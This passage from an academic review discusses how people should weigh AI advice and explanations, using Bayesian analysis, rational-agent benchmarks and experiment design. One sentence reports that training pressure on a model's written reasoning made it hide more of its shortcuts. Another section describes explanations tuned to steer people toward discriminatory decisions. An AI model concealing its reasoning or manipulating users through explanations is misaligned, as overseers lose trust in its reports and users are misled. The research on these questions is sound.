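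Developers can also tune explanations to persuade. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, show how little this takes. They used four yes-or-no tasks: predicting someone's income, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, judging whether a text was biased, and judging whether a text was toxic. Each explanation scored how much each fact or word had pushed the AI towards its answer. They first recorded 272 people's decisions and trained a small neural network to predict what a person would decide, given the case, the AI's answer and the explanation. The network was right 65% to 79% of the time, depending on the task.

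Li and Yin then searched for scores that would shift the network's prediction of a person's decision towards a target. They required only that the scores add up in favor of the AI's actual answer. The search started from random numbers and did not use the AI model, so the scores contained no information about how the AI had reached its answer.

In one test, Li and Yin tuned explanations to try to push people towards discriminatory predictions, such as that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. On the income and reoffending tasks, people who saw the tuned explanations made errors that differed significantly more between groups than the errors of people who saw standard ones. When people judged biased texts, the difference between groups was significantly larger on another measure of fairness. The evidence for toxic texts was weaker. People rated the tuned explanations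 as no less transparent or useful than the standard ones, which suggests that they noticed nothing wrong, although this evidence is indirect because different people rated each kind.

In another test, Li and Yin tuned the explanations for accuracy. Their target was the answer from a statistical method that combined the AI's prediction with people's independent judgments. These combined answers were generally more accurate than either source alone. The explanations made people significantly more accurate on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, which involved toxic texts, people were already more than 80% accurate. Both tests used the same technique, so how convincing an explanation looked depended on the target Li and Yin chose. A user would need to know who tuned an explanation, and for what purpose, to judge how much a convincing one should raise their confidence.

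Training can also make explanations less informative. In a safety report that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Google describes a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. During that run, the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone who suspects that explanations are tuned can still give them some weight. In Hahn and colleagues' model, what a source reports depends on both the truth and the source's reliability, and the two combine into one likelihood ratio. Suppose the explanations are equally likely to be honest or tuned. Honest explanations look sound for 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, while tuned explanations look sound for 90% of both. On average, then, explanations look sound for 90% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so a sound-looking explanation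 should raise confidence from 80% to about 83%, about half the increase that would be justified if the explanations were known to be honest.

The best way to find the ratio for a real interface is to show users explanations for answers already known to be right or wrong, ask which explanations look sound, and divide the rate for right answers by the rate for wrong ones. Published acceptance rates allow a rougher estimate. In the used-car experiment, people without explanations accepted right advice 1.17 times as often as wrong advice, and people with explanations 1.20 times as often, so the explanations barely helped them tell the two apart. In the quality-scoring experiment at the end of the previous section, the figure was 2.7 without explanations and 4.6 with them. These figures also reflect people's own knowledge, so only the change between the groups shows what the explanations added.

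### How closely people follow the rule

The evidence suggests that people can do a rough version of this reasoning. *The appeal to expert opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2016) presents a Bayesian model of how convincing a claim should be when an expert supports it, based on the expert's expertise and trustworthiness. In two experiments, people's ratings broadly matched the model's predictions. Hahn and colleagues had earlier found that people combine the strength of an argument with the reliability of its source roughly as the rule requires, so that a reliable source makes a larger difference when the argument is strong. Neither set of results concerns AI advice, but in both, people weighed a source's reliability instead of ignoring it or deferring completely.

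Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, tested a Bayesian model of how people interpret AI explanations. They used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced an AI's decision. Participants looked at photographs and guessed which of two labels an image-recognition system had given each one. The model's starting beliefs came from the guesses of people who saw no map. Yang and colleagues also asked people to mark the regions they would point to for each label, and assumed that a map would favor a label more strongly the more it resembled those markings. The model's predictions correlated at .86 with the guesses of people who saw the maps.

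This is good evidence that people can weigh an explanation's content and not only its presence. But the participants were guessing the AI's answer, not the correct one. As Buçinca and colleagues warned, such tasks draw people's attention to the AI in a way that ordinary decisions may not.

The inference also has a weakness. If people judge an explanation by how closely it resembles the reasons they would give themselves, one that repeats their own mistake will look sound to them. The likelihood ratio therefore depends on the reader as well as the system. A specialist might judge 90% of the explanations for right answers to be sound, but only 20% of those for wrong answers. A sound-looking explanation should then raise the specialist's confidence from 80% to about 95%. For a novice who also accepts 90% of the explanations for right answers but accepts 85% of those for wrong ones, confidence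 should rise only to about 81%. Novices therefore have the least reason to be swayed by a sound-looking explanation, but they may find it hard to tell that they are novices.

People can reach roughly the right conclusion without calculating anything. *The Bias-and-Expertise Model* (2025), which concerns how people judge political sources, distinguishes the reasoning problem people solve from the mental steps they use to solve it. Their conclusions can fit a Bayesian model even if the steps are not Bayesian. This weakens the contrast between the two readings of explained advice. "It gave reasons, so I'll trust it a bit more" is a quick cue of the kind dual-process theory describes, but in the imaginary market it leads to the correct five-point rise. A better way to separate the readings is to test whether people respond when the ratio changes. Someone who learns that every system now explains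 itself, but still gives explained answers extra credit, is no longer making a reasonable inference.

### Ignoring how common each outcome is

Others use Bayes' rule to argue that overreliance is a bias. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, treat it as a form of base-rate neglect, the tendency to judge a case by the evidence about it and ignore how common the outcome is. In an example they take from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a hiring specialist studies a résumé to predict whether a candidate for a manager's job will stay for three years, but forgets to consider what share of managers in the field stay that long.

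Mikhaylova and colleagues suggest that people often treat an AI's answer the way the specialist treats the résumé. Suppose that only 10% of managers stay for three years, and that an AI predicts "will stay" for 90% of those who do (its recall) and 20% of those who do not (its false positive rate). The starting odds are 1 to 9 and the likelihood ratio is 4.5, so a "will stay" prediction raises the odds to 1 to 2, or a one in three chance that the candidate stays.

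Mikhaylova and colleagues describe two mistakes people may make here. They may start by treating the two outcomes as equally likely, which would give 82%. Or they may confuse the chance that the AI predicts "will stay" for a person who stays with the chance that a person stays when the AI predicts it, which would give 90%. Either way, they would accept a prediction that is probably false.

The example also shows a limit of the earlier calculations, which started from the AI's overall accuracy. The right starting point is how often the AI's answers of a particular kind are correct. This AI is right 81% of the time, about the same as the one in the earlier example, but its "will leave" predictions are right almost 99% of the time and its "will stay" predictions only 33%. If a sound-looking explanation with a ratio of 1.5 came with a "will stay" prediction, the chance of staying would rise only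 to 43%. Starting from the overall accuracy would give about 86%, which is far too high.

This account lets us judge a decision even when the correct answer is unknown or won't be known for years, as is common in hiring, because we can check whether the person took the base rate into account. Mikhaylova and colleagues propose an interface that would make this easier. The user first gives their own prediction and its probability. The system then shows the AI's prediction, recall and false positive rate, and calculates the combined probability. The user can move a slider to see how much the result depends on their first estimate. The design has not yet been tested in an experiment, so we do not know whether people would use the slider sensibly.

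The claim that people who accept wrong AI answers are neglecting base rates is also untested, and a high overreliance rate can't establish it. An experiment could test it by making one outcome rarer without changing the AI's recall or false positive rate. Only people who take base rates into account would become warier of predictions of the rare outcome. When the outcomes are about equally common, neglecting the base rate doesn't make people's judgments worse.

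The account also explains why people accept AI advice better than it explains why they accept it more when it comes with reasons, since people could neglect the base rate either way. Mikhaylova and colleagues cite research showing that people asked how likely an outcome is tend to answer the easier question of how good the evidence is. A well-written explanation makes the evidence seem better, so it could strengthen this habit. The researchers do not make this connection, and it would need its own test.

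### Giving good explanations extra credit

Even people who start with the right odds may give explanations more weight than Bayes' rule allows. The philosopher Igor Douven argues in *The Ecological Rationality of Explanatory Reasoning* (2020) that this can be reasonable. He is writing about people who believe a hypothesis more strongly because it would explain the facts well, not about reasons given by an adviser. But an AI's written argument often presents its answer as the best explanation of the facts, so a reader who finds a hypothesis more believable when it explains the facts well is likely to find that answer more believable too.

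The evidence that people do this comes from an experiment by Douven and Schupbach, who showed participants two urns of 40 balls. Urn A held 30 black and 10 white balls, and urn B held 15 black and 25 white. The experimenter tossed a coin to choose an urn, kept the choice secret, and drew ten balls from that urn one at a time. After each draw, participants rated how well each urn would explain the balls drawn so far, and estimated the probability that the chosen urn was A.

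Bayes' rule gives the correct probabilities. A black ball on the first draw is twice as likely from urn A as from urn B, so the probability of urn A should rise from 50% to 67%. If participants had followed the rule, their ratings of the explanations would not have helped predict their estimates once the correct probabilities were known. But a statistical model that used the difference between the two ratings predicted the estimates far better than one that used only the correct probabilities. When participants thought a hypothesis explained the draws well, they tended to give it extra probability and its rival less.

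One objection is that this could be random error. The psychologists Costello and Watts have shown that mistakes in remembering past events can produce several well-known biases, even in people who reason correctly from what they remember. In *Can the Evidence for Explanatory Reasoning Be Explained Away?* (2020), Douven replies that participants could look at a picture of the urns' contents at any time, so they needed to remember less. There is also no reason to expect random errors to correlate with each person's ratings of the explanations.

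According to Douven, most researchers who have considered the matter would call the extra credit a bias. The best-known argument for their view is the dynamic Dutch book. If someone revises their beliefs other than by Bayes' rule, a bettor can offer them a series of bets that each look fair at the time but together guarantee a loss. Douven answers that this result considers the rule for changing beliefs in isolation. Some people who break Bayes' rule can avoid the guaranteed loss if they also follow certain sensible decision rules, such as thinking ahead before accepting any bet.

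Douven argues for explanation-based rules because they can be faster than Bayes' rule. In earlier comparisons, they tended to reach the truth sooner, while Bayes' rule was somewhat more accurate on average. The best balance between speed and accuracy depends on the situation. Explanation-based rules can be adjusted to suit different situations by changing how much credit they give a good explanation, whereas Bayes' rule has no such setting. Douven's computer simulations show that, in some situations, explanation-based rules strike the better balance.

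This defense of using AI advice works only when evidence arrives over time and an early conclusion is useful, as when a doctor must choose whether to start treatment before all the test results are back. In most of the experiments on AI advice, people saw one explanation for each case and researchers scored only whether the final answer was right, so giving an explanation extra credit could only reduce accuracy. For instance, someone who is 90% accurate alone and disagrees with the AI from the earlier example should keep their own answer, because even with a sound-looking explanation there is only a 40% chance that the AI is right. If extra credit raised their estimate of that chance by a little over ten percentage points, they would switch and would usually be wrong.

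Douven judges a habit by whether it serves people well in their situation, and a habit can stop serving them well when the situation changes. People may have learned to trust advice more when a human adviser explains it well, because people usually need some understanding of a subject to explain it well. The same increase in trust is probably too large for a language model that can argue fluently for either answer.

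## Working out what an ideal decision-maker would do

We can use Bayes' rule to work out how confident a person should be in one answer. To judge a whole study or interface, we also need to know what score the best possible decision-maker would have reached with the same information, and how many wrong AI answers that decision-maker would have accepted.

The overreliance rate compares people with someone who already knows the correct answers. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, show the problem with this comparison. Suppose a loan officer receives two identical applications, and the AI predicts that both borrowers will repay. One repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, the officer should have followed the AI on one application and overruled it on the other, though nobody could have told them apart.

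Fok and Weld propose judging the officer's strategy instead. Following the AI is then appropriate whenever the officer could expect it to do better than their own judgment. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) similarly argues that any definition of appropriate reliance should allow for the limited information people have when they decide. Guo and colleagues' 2024 framework turns this idea into a calculation.

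### Stating the decision problem

The calculation starts from a full statement of the decision problem. In an example from Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, a physician decides whether to order a biopsy. The statement has five parts:

- The state is the unknown fact that matters, here whether the patient has the disease.
- The choices are to order the biopsy or not.
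- The information is whatever the physician sees before choosing, such as an X-ray, the AI's risk score and perhaps an explanation.
- The data-generating model says how the information and the state go together, for example how many patients with this kind of X-ray and this score have the disease.
- The payoffs give the value of each choice in each state. Here, a biopsy that finds the disease earns 1 point, a biopsy that finds nothing earns 0, and doing no biopsy earns a fixed amount in between.

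The payoffs determine how likely disease must be before the physician should order a biopsy. If skipping the biopsy earns 0.5, the physician should order one whenever the chance of disease is above 50%. If skipping it earns 0.2, the threshold is 20%.

To study reliance, Guo and colleagues simplify the original problem. The person answers alone and then sees the AI's answer. An ideal decision-maker, who sees the case and both answers and knows the data-generating model, chooses which answer to submit. The analysis leaves out cases where the person and the AI agree, because either choice gives the same result.

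### The baseline and the benchmark

In a hypothetical set of 100 yes-or-no cases, a person and an AI always disagree, so exactly one of them is right each time. A right answer earns one point. The cases come in three kinds, and the AI is right on 80% of the routine ones, 60% of the difficult ones and 30% of the odd ones.

| Kind of case | Cases | AI is right | Person is right | Better choice | Points from better choice |
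|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 40 | 32 | 8 | AI | 32 |
| Difficult | 40 | 24 | 16 | AI | 24 |
| Odd | 20 | 6 | 14 | Person | 14 |
| All | 100 | 62 | 38 | | 70 |

The rational baseline is the best score anyone can reach without looking at individual cases. Always following the AI scores 62 and never following it scores 38, so the baseline is 62.

The rational-agent benchmark is the best score anyone can reach by using the information in each case. The ideal decision-maker picks whichever answer is more likely to be right for that kind of case:

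benchmark = (40 × 0.8) + (40 × 0.6) + (20 × 0.7) = 70

The 8-point difference between the benchmark and the baseline is the most anyone can gain by judging case by case. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on the routine and difficult cases, 80 of the 100, so the appropriate reliance level is 80%. Guo and colleagues say people over-rely if their reliance is above the appropriate level and under-rely if it is below.

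The ideal decision-maker accepts 8 of the AI's wrong answers on the routine cases and 16 on the difficult ones. That is 24 of its 38 wrong answers, an overreliance rate of 63%, even though the ideal decision-maker makes no mistakes in reasoning. Trusting the person on the difficult cases too would cut the rate to 21%, but it would lose 24 right answers to avoid 16 wrong ones, and the score would fall to 62.

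If explanations persuaded someone to switch from this cautious policy to the ideal one, their overreliance rate would triple and their score would rise by 8 points.

The gain looks smaller once we count all the cases. Suppose the person and the AI also agree on 200 other cases and are right on 180 of them. The AI alone is then 80.7% accurate, and the ideal decision-maker 83.3%. Even perfect use of the information adds less than three percentage points, which a small experiment could easily miss.

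Changing the payoffs can greatly change the ideal behavior. Suppose that in all 100 cases the AI says a patient is ill and the doctor thinks the patient is healthy. If missing an illness is three times as bad as ordering an unneeded test, the doctor should follow the AI whenever it has more than a 25% chance of being right. The AI exceeds that threshold in all three kinds of case, so the ideal doctor accepts all 38 wrong answers. If an unneeded test is three times as bad as a missed illness, the threshold rises to 75%, and the ideal doctor follows the AI only on routine cases and accepts 8 wrong answers. So the ideal overreliance rate could be 100%, 63% or 21%, depending on the payoffs.

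When researchers do not know the payoffs, Guo, Ustun and Hullman suggest repeating the calculation for every possible threshold and reporting the worst case. With these 100 cases, the worst-case gain from judging each case individually would be zero, because someone with a threshold below 30% should follow the AI every time.

### Splitting the shortfall into two losses

People usually score below the benchmark. They may follow the AI too often or too rarely, or they may follow it on the wrong cases. To separate these errors, Guo and colleagues calculate a third score, the best that anyone could reach while following the AI exactly as often as the person did. They then express both losses as shares of the gap between the benchmark and the baseline:

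reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at the person's reliance level) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (best score at the person's reliance level − person's actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Suppose someone follows the AI on 80 of the 100 cases but picks them at random. They get 62% of those 80 right and 38% of the other 20, for a total of 57.2 points. Their reliance level is ideal, so their reliance loss is zero. The whole 12.8-point shortfall is discrimination loss, which is 1.6 when divided by 8. If the two losses add up to more than 1, the person would have done better by applying the best fixed rule to every case.

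Someone who follows the AI on 90 cases has to include at least 10 of the odd ones, where the AI is usually wrong. The best score at that level is 66: 56 from the routine and difficult cases, 3 from the odd cases where they follow the AI, and 7 from the odd cases where they don't. If they score 60, they have lost 4 points by following the AI too often and 6 by following it on the wrong cases, so their losses are 0.5 and 0.75.

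| Reliance level | Best possible score | Reliance loss | Wrong AI answers accepted at that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 62 | 1.0 | 8 of 38 |
| 60% | 66 | 0.5 | 16 of 38 |
| 80% | 70 | 0 | 24 of 38 |
| 90% | 66 | 0.5 | 31 of 38 |
| 100% | 62 | 1.0 | 38 of 38 |

In this example, following the AI 20 percentage points too often lowers the score as much as following it 40 percentage points too rarely. Guo and colleagues therefore measure the loss in points scored, not by the distance from the ideal reliance level. If the AI and the person are equally likely to be right on every kind of case, all reliance levels give the same score, so none is a mistake.

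The reliance loss is easy to misread, however. Someone who follows the AI on a random 80% of cases has no reliance loss, but if they cannot tell the kinds of case apart, they should follow it every time and score 62 instead of 57.2. Following it every time gives a reliance loss of 1.0, even though nobody who cannot tell the cases apart could do better. A reliance level of 80% is ideal only for people who can pick the right 80 cases. The two losses show where points were lost, but a verdict of bias also depends on what the person could have known, which the next section discusses.

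How to reduce a discrimination loss depends on its cause. Guo and colleagues suggest giving people information about the AI's accuracy if they misjudge how likely it is to be right on a given kind of case, and about people's own average performance if they misjudge how likely they are to be right themselves.

Help is also useful only if it can change a decision. Suppose an explanation lets people recognize routine cases but not tell difficult cases from odd ones. They should follow the AI on the routine cases, which earns 32 points. The AI is right on 30 of the remaining 60 cases, so they earn 30 points there whether or not they follow it. Their total is 62, the same as without the explanation. An explanation that let them recognize the odd cases would be worth the full 8 points.

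The method suits yes-or-no questions best. If there are five options, the person and the AI may both be wrong, and a careful decision-maker might choose a third answer that the reduced problem does not allow. If the answer is a number, someone who valued a house at $160,000 and then sees the AI's estimate of $135,000 may settle on a figure in between. Guo and colleagues leave such tasks for future work.

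### Grouping real cases

In the example, we knew the three kinds of case and the AI's accuracy on each. In a real experiment, every X-ray or product review may be unique, so a researcher has to decide which ones count as the same kind.

If the researcher treats each case as its own kind, the AI will seem to be always right on some kinds and always wrong on others. The "ideal" decision-maker would then score 100 by following the AI on exactly the 62 cases where it was right. The appropriate reliance level would drop from 80% to 62%, and someone who followed the AI on the 80 cases where they should have would seem to over-rely. This brings back the problem with the loan applications, because the benchmark depends on hindsight.

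Guo and colleagues therefore calculate two versions of the benchmark. Treating each case as unique gives an upper limit. For a lower limit, they group similar cases by computer and work out the best choice for each group. Larger groups can only lower the score, because they hide differences that a perfect reader could use. Smaller groups risk fitting chance patterns in the data. To check for this, they find the best choices on one part of the data and test them on another. If the score falls sharply on the second part, the groups are too small.

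### Why an explanation adds nothing for an ideal agent

So far the ideal decision-maker has seen the case and both answers but no explanation. Guo and colleagues remark in a footnote to their 2024 paper that adding an explanation would change nothing. Guo, Ustun and Hullman later proved this for explanations computed only from the case and the AI's prediction, such as scores for how much each fact influenced the prediction. An ideal agent who already has the case and the prediction gets the same expected score with or without such an explanation.

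The proof uses a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. One piece of information is a garbling of another if someone could produce it from the other, perhaps by adding random noise, without knowing anything more about the true state. A blurred copy of a photograph is a garbling of the photograph. Blackwell's theorem implies that an ideal agent does at least as well with the original as with the garbling, whatever the decision and the payoffs, because the agent could always blur the photograph and then act as they would have with the blurred copy. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) states the consequence that garbling can lower expected payoffs but cannot raise them.

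The proof applies this in both directions. Someone with the case and the prediction could run the explanation software themselves, so the case, prediction and explanation together are a garbling of the case and prediction. Someone with all three could ignore the explanation, so the case and prediction are also a garbling of all three. Each set of information is at least as good as the other, so they are equally good.

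Suppose the AI highlights words in each of the 100 cases, and the highlights look relevant in 90% of routine cases, 90% of difficult ones and 30% of odd ones. Within each kind of case, whether the highlights look relevant is unrelated to whether the AI is right. The highlights then look relevant in 78 cases, and on average the AI is right in 52.2 of these and in 9.8 of the other 22.

People who cannot tell the kinds apart should follow the AI when the highlights look relevant and trust themselves otherwise, which raises their score from 62 to 64.4. The explanation is diagnostic for them in the sense of the previous section, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.24.

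For an ideal agent, the same explanation has a likelihood ratio of 1. When a case is odd, and the agent knows it, the AI has a 30% chance of being right whether or not the highlights look relevant, so the agent still rejects the AI's answer and scores 70.

No explanation of this type can raise anyone's performance above the benchmark, so Guo, Ustun and Hullman recommend that researchers calculate the most it could achieve before they run an experiment. If the benchmark is barely above the baseline, the explanations can add little, and a disappointing result reflects the task more than the explanations. In their biopsy example, calculated from hospital records, the benchmark exceeded the baseline by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline score.

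People who start below the baseline can gain more than this gap from explanations. If explanations took the person who chose at random to 70, they would gain 12.8 points, although the gap is only 8. They could have gained 4.8 of those points by learning that the AI is usually right and always following it.

### What the proof takes for granted

Guo, Ustun and Hullman write that offering people this kind of explanation "assumes irrationality". But someone whose decision changes because of an explanation would be biased only if they met the proof's assumptions, which are extremely demanding.

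A corollary of the theorem shows how demanding its assumptions are. If the ideal agent can see everything the AI uses, then the AI's prediction is also useless to the agent, which could work out the best choice from the case alone. Anyone who takes the theorem to mean that people should ignore explanations would have to say that they should ignore AI advice too. But a person who is right 70% of the time can clearly learn something from an AI that is right 80% of the time.

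One assumption of the theorem is that the agent knows the data-generating model, including how often the AI is right on each kind of case, which real users rarely know. In the previous section's imaginary market, people did not know whether their system was good or poor, and the presence of an explanation helped them guess. The theorem does not rule out this inference, because it assumes an agent with nothing left to learn about the system. It also does not rule out losing confidence in a system that gives an unsound explanation, such as the AI in Fok and Weld's example that diagnoses lung cancer by pointing to something outside the lung.

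The proof also assumes that the agent can use every detail of a case without effort. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that says whether a maze has a way through. A drawing of the maze contains the answer, so an ideal agent would see it at once and gain nothing from being shown the path. Most people would have to search for a route, but if the AI draws one, they only need to follow the line and check that it crosses no walls.

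Computer scientists have made the same point about information in general. A coded message contains its meaning, in the sense that someone with unlimited computing power could recover it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) instead defines information as what can be extracted with limited computing power. By that definition, decoding the message creates usable information, even though it adds nothing that was not in the original.

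### How explanations help people with limits

Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe several ways a person can fall short of the ideal, and explanations help with them differently. A person may perceive the case imperfectly, for instance by overlooking a number in a long table. An explanation helps here if seeing what it implies about the answer is easier than working out the answer from the table.

Another person may understand the case correctly but not always choose the best option, perhaps because they are short of time. They can use the explanation to check whether the AI relied on the same facts they would have, judge from that how likely it is to be right, and then lean towards its answer or their own.

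Someone who knows nothing about the subject or the AI's record cannot assess the AI's reasons, so an explanation has to directly give them the probability that the answer is right. Jessica Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, finds it ironic that researchers often do not count such probabilities as explanations.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that explanations can work this way. In one experiment, 421 people estimated the prices of 12 houses from six facts about each, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The researchers relabeled two of the facts, the year of remodeling and the quality of the materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and altered their scales, so participants could make little use of them. One version of the AI had learned how these features affect prices.

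With that AI, seeing only its estimate reduced people's average error by 5.96 percentage points. A standard explanation, which showed how many dollars each feature added to or took off the estimate, did no better, reducing error by 5.88 points. A third group saw the standard explanation with highlights on the features where the AI's information was most likely to improve on people's own guesses, which the researchers had worked out from guesses collected beforehand. Its error fell by 6.94 points. An ideal agent, who would know what the disguised features meant for the price, would have gained nothing from the highlights. With another AI that was about as accurate but did not use the disguised features, the highlighted explanations reduced error by only 5.31 points.

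The improvement is modest, and the researchers designed the task so that the AI would know something people did not. But the standard explanation described the AI's calculation in full and did not help, while the highlights pointed to what people were missing.

Explanations can also hurt people who depart from the ideal. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) studies a broad class of rules for revising beliefs, which distort the correct probabilities in the same way whatever the evidence. Within this class, only Bayes' rule guarantees both that more information never does harm and that it always helps in at least one decision.

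The highlighted words in the 100 cases show how the harm can arise. Suppose someone can tell the three kinds of case apart and would score 70 without explanations. If relevant-looking highlights persuade them to follow the AI on 6 of the odd cases, they get 1.8 of those right on average instead of 4.2, and their score falls by 2.4 points to 67.6. The same explanations would raise the score of someone who cannot tell the cases apart by 2.4 points.

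Researchers disagree about which explanations are useful. Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer, as the path through the maze does. Even that path can only confirm that the maze has a way out, since a path that runs through a wall doesn't prove there is none. Guo, Ustun and Hullman think this view is too narrow. A notice that an AI is unreliable doesn't let a doctor verify any particular answer, but it can lead them to give more weight to what they have seen in the patient. In the 100 cases, a notice that the AI does badly on odd cases would be worth 8 points to anyone who can recognize an odd case, even though they still couldn't check any of the AI's answers.

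### Explanations that bring in outside knowledge

The theorem covers only explanations that someone could produce from the case and the prediction. Many explanations contain more than that.

Sometimes the AI has data that the person does not. Suppose a loan officer sees only an application form, while the AI also has the applicant's payment history. An explanation that mentions three missed payments gives the officer new information that even an ideal agent in the officer's position could use. People may also know things that the AI doesn't, such as how a patient looks and sounds. The benchmark is then too low if researchers calculate it only from the AI's data. Guo, Ustun and Hullman check for this by adding people's unaided decisions to the ideal agent's information. If the agent's score goes up, those decisions must contain information missing from the data.

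An explanation can also come from an outside source. Fok and Weld give the example of asking where Albert Einstein was born. If an AI answers "Ulm" and shows a passage from a trusted encyclopedia that says so, the reader can confirm the answer. The proof does not apply here because nobody could produce that passage from the question and the answer alone. For the same reason, it does not apply to the evidence documents in the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues.

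Explanations that a language model writes from memory are harder to classify. Formally, they may depend only on the question and the answer, since the model's stored knowledge is the same for every question. An agent who knew everything the model had learned would learn nothing from them. But a reader who has forgotten which drugs interact may learn it from the explanation, and could have good reason to change their answer. The theorem's assumptions fail for that reader in the same way as for someone facing the maze.

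In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. The participants answered questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, read an analysis by one of eight language models, and could then revise their answers. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. On average across the models, they switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 2.81% of cases. No group saw the models' answers without the analysis, so we do not know how much of the improvement came from the reasoning.

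Cheng and colleagues treat the harmful switches as a safety problem caused partly by the way the models phrase their analyses. They classified the reasons people gave for their revisions and found that the most common pattern, in 58.9% of the cases, was "authority bias", meaning that people deferred to the AI because they saw it as a reliable or expert source.

Much of that deference was sensible by the standard of the ideal decision-maker. The models were right in 65.0% of cases, so always following them would have beaten both the participants' unaided score and their final score. Even someone who uses advice well cannot avoid some harmful switches. In the 100-case example, the ideal decision-maker gives up 24 right answers for wrong ones and gains 56 right answers by the same policy.

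## Checking whether people were told enough to be called biased

The ideal decision-maker in the 100 cases knows how often the AI is right on each kind of case. Participants in an experiment know only what the researchers tell them, what they learn during the experiment and what they knew already. If they score below this benchmark because they lacked that information, their lower score isn't evidence that they reasoned badly.

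*Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025) argues that researchers can call people's decisions biased only if a rational person could have worked out the best response from the information participants received. The best response is the choice with the highest expected payoff. Real participants may still miss it.

### A checklist for reading a study

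The test comes down to five questions:

1. Choices: did participants know every option open to them?
2. States: did they know what could turn out to be true, for example that each flight would be either late or on time?
3. Payoff rule: did they know what each choice would earn or cost in each state?
4. Probabilities: could they work out how likely each state was in the case in front of them? They need either that probability itself, or the base rate and how often the AI is right in each kind of case.
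5. Scoring: did the researchers judge decisions by the same payoff rule that they gave participants?

Researchers often score people by a different rule from the one that sets their pay. If everyone earns the same flat fee, a rational person who cares only about money should answer as fast as possible, but the researchers score accuracy. Bonuses can cause a subtler mismatch, as in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Nobody could earn the bonuses by always copying the AI, so someone trying to earn them had a reason to overrule it even in some cases where it was more likely to be right.

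Researchers should also score the choice rather than its outcome. Suppose getting wet is five times as bad as carrying an umbrella for nothing. An umbrella is then worth carrying whenever the chance of rain is above one in six, or about 17%, so anyone who sees a 30% chance should take one. Scoring by outcome would count this correct decision as a mistake on the seven days in ten when it stays dry. The overreliance rate has the same flaw, as Fok and Weld showed with the two identical loan applications.

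### The flight-booking example

Hullman and colleagues demonstrate the test on an imaginary study in which 500 people decide whether to book each of 20 flights. For each flight, they see details such as route and airline, an AI's prediction of whether it will be late, and a figure between 50% and 100% described as the model's confidence in that prediction. In half of the design, they also see an explanation of how the flight's details contributed to the prediction. Participants start with $10 and lose $0.50 each time they book a late flight or turn down a punctual one. They know that the AI is right on 80% of the flights, but not how common late flights are, and they get no feedback as they go.

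The group with explanations accepts significantly more of the AI's wrong predictions, and the researchers conclude that explanations promote overreliance.

Participants knew the choices, the states and the payoff rule, but could not work out the probabilities. The table shows two worlds that fit what they knew. In each, the AI is right on 80% of late flights and 80% of on-time ones. This comparison does not yet include the flight details or the confidence figure.

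| | 50 in 100 flights are late | 10 in 100 flights are late |
|---|---|---|
| "Late" predictions that are right | 40 of 50 (80%) | 8 of 26 (31%) |
| "On time" predictions that are right | 40 of 50 (80%) | 72 of 74 (97%) |
| Best response to a "late" prediction | Turn the flight down | Book it anyway |
| Average pay for always following the AI | $8 | $8 |
| Average pay for booking every flight | $5 | $9 |

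If late flights are common, participants should accept every prediction, including the wrong ones, so explanations that raise acceptance of wrong predictions may be moving people towards the best response. If late flights are rare, 18 of every 20 wrong predictions are false warnings, and accepting more of them loses money. Participants had no way to know how common late flights were. People who have had many delays in the past year will be more likely to accept the warnings than people who have had few, and both may be reasoning correctly from their own guesses. Hullman and colleagues call such differences "heterogeneity by design", because the researchers created them by leaving information out.

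The confidence figure could have supplied the missing information, but Hullman and colleagues object that it gives the chance of a correct prediction given only the flight's details, rather than both the details and the prediction. These two chances are the same if the AI always makes the same prediction for the same details. They can differ when the figure is an average over many flights. Among all the flights marked 80%, "on time" predictions may be right much more often than "late" ones. The stronger objection is that participants read only that the figure was the model's confidence, so they couldn't tell what it was an average of.

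### Repairing the study

The simplest fix is to show participants the probability that the AI's prediction is right for the flight they are judging, and to say clearly that this is what the figure means. They then don't need a base rate. Researchers could instead state how common late flights are and how often the AI is right about late flights and about punctual ones, or show participants a set of past flights with their details, predictions and outcomes before the task. Feedback after each decision also helps, but people learn little from 20 flights, and researchers have to allow for participants' beliefs changing as they learn.

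The repair changes the meaning of the result. If the corrected figures still run from 50% to 100%, and both kinds of error still cost $0.50, the best response is to follow the AI on every flight. A participant who did so would have an overreliance rate of 100%, and the group with explanations would be closer to the best response than the group without.

To catch people following the AI too much, the study needs flights on which they should overrule it, and another payoff rule in the paper would provide some. Under that rule, booking a punctual flight earns $0.50 and booking a late one loses $1, while turning down a punctual flight loses $0.50 and turning down a late one earns $0.80. A rational person then turns down any flight with more than about a 36% chance of being late. If the AI predicts "on time" with a 60% chance of being right, the flight has a 40% chance of being late, so they should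 not book it even though the prediction is probably correct. A participant who books because the explanation was convincing has made a mistake the researchers can identify.

Hullman and colleagues also suggest asking participants for the probability that the flight will be late, since someone who is 51% sure and someone who is 99% sure may make the same booking. Researchers should then pay participants using a proper scoring rule, under which reporting their true belief maximizes their expected earnings.

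### Four ways to lose points

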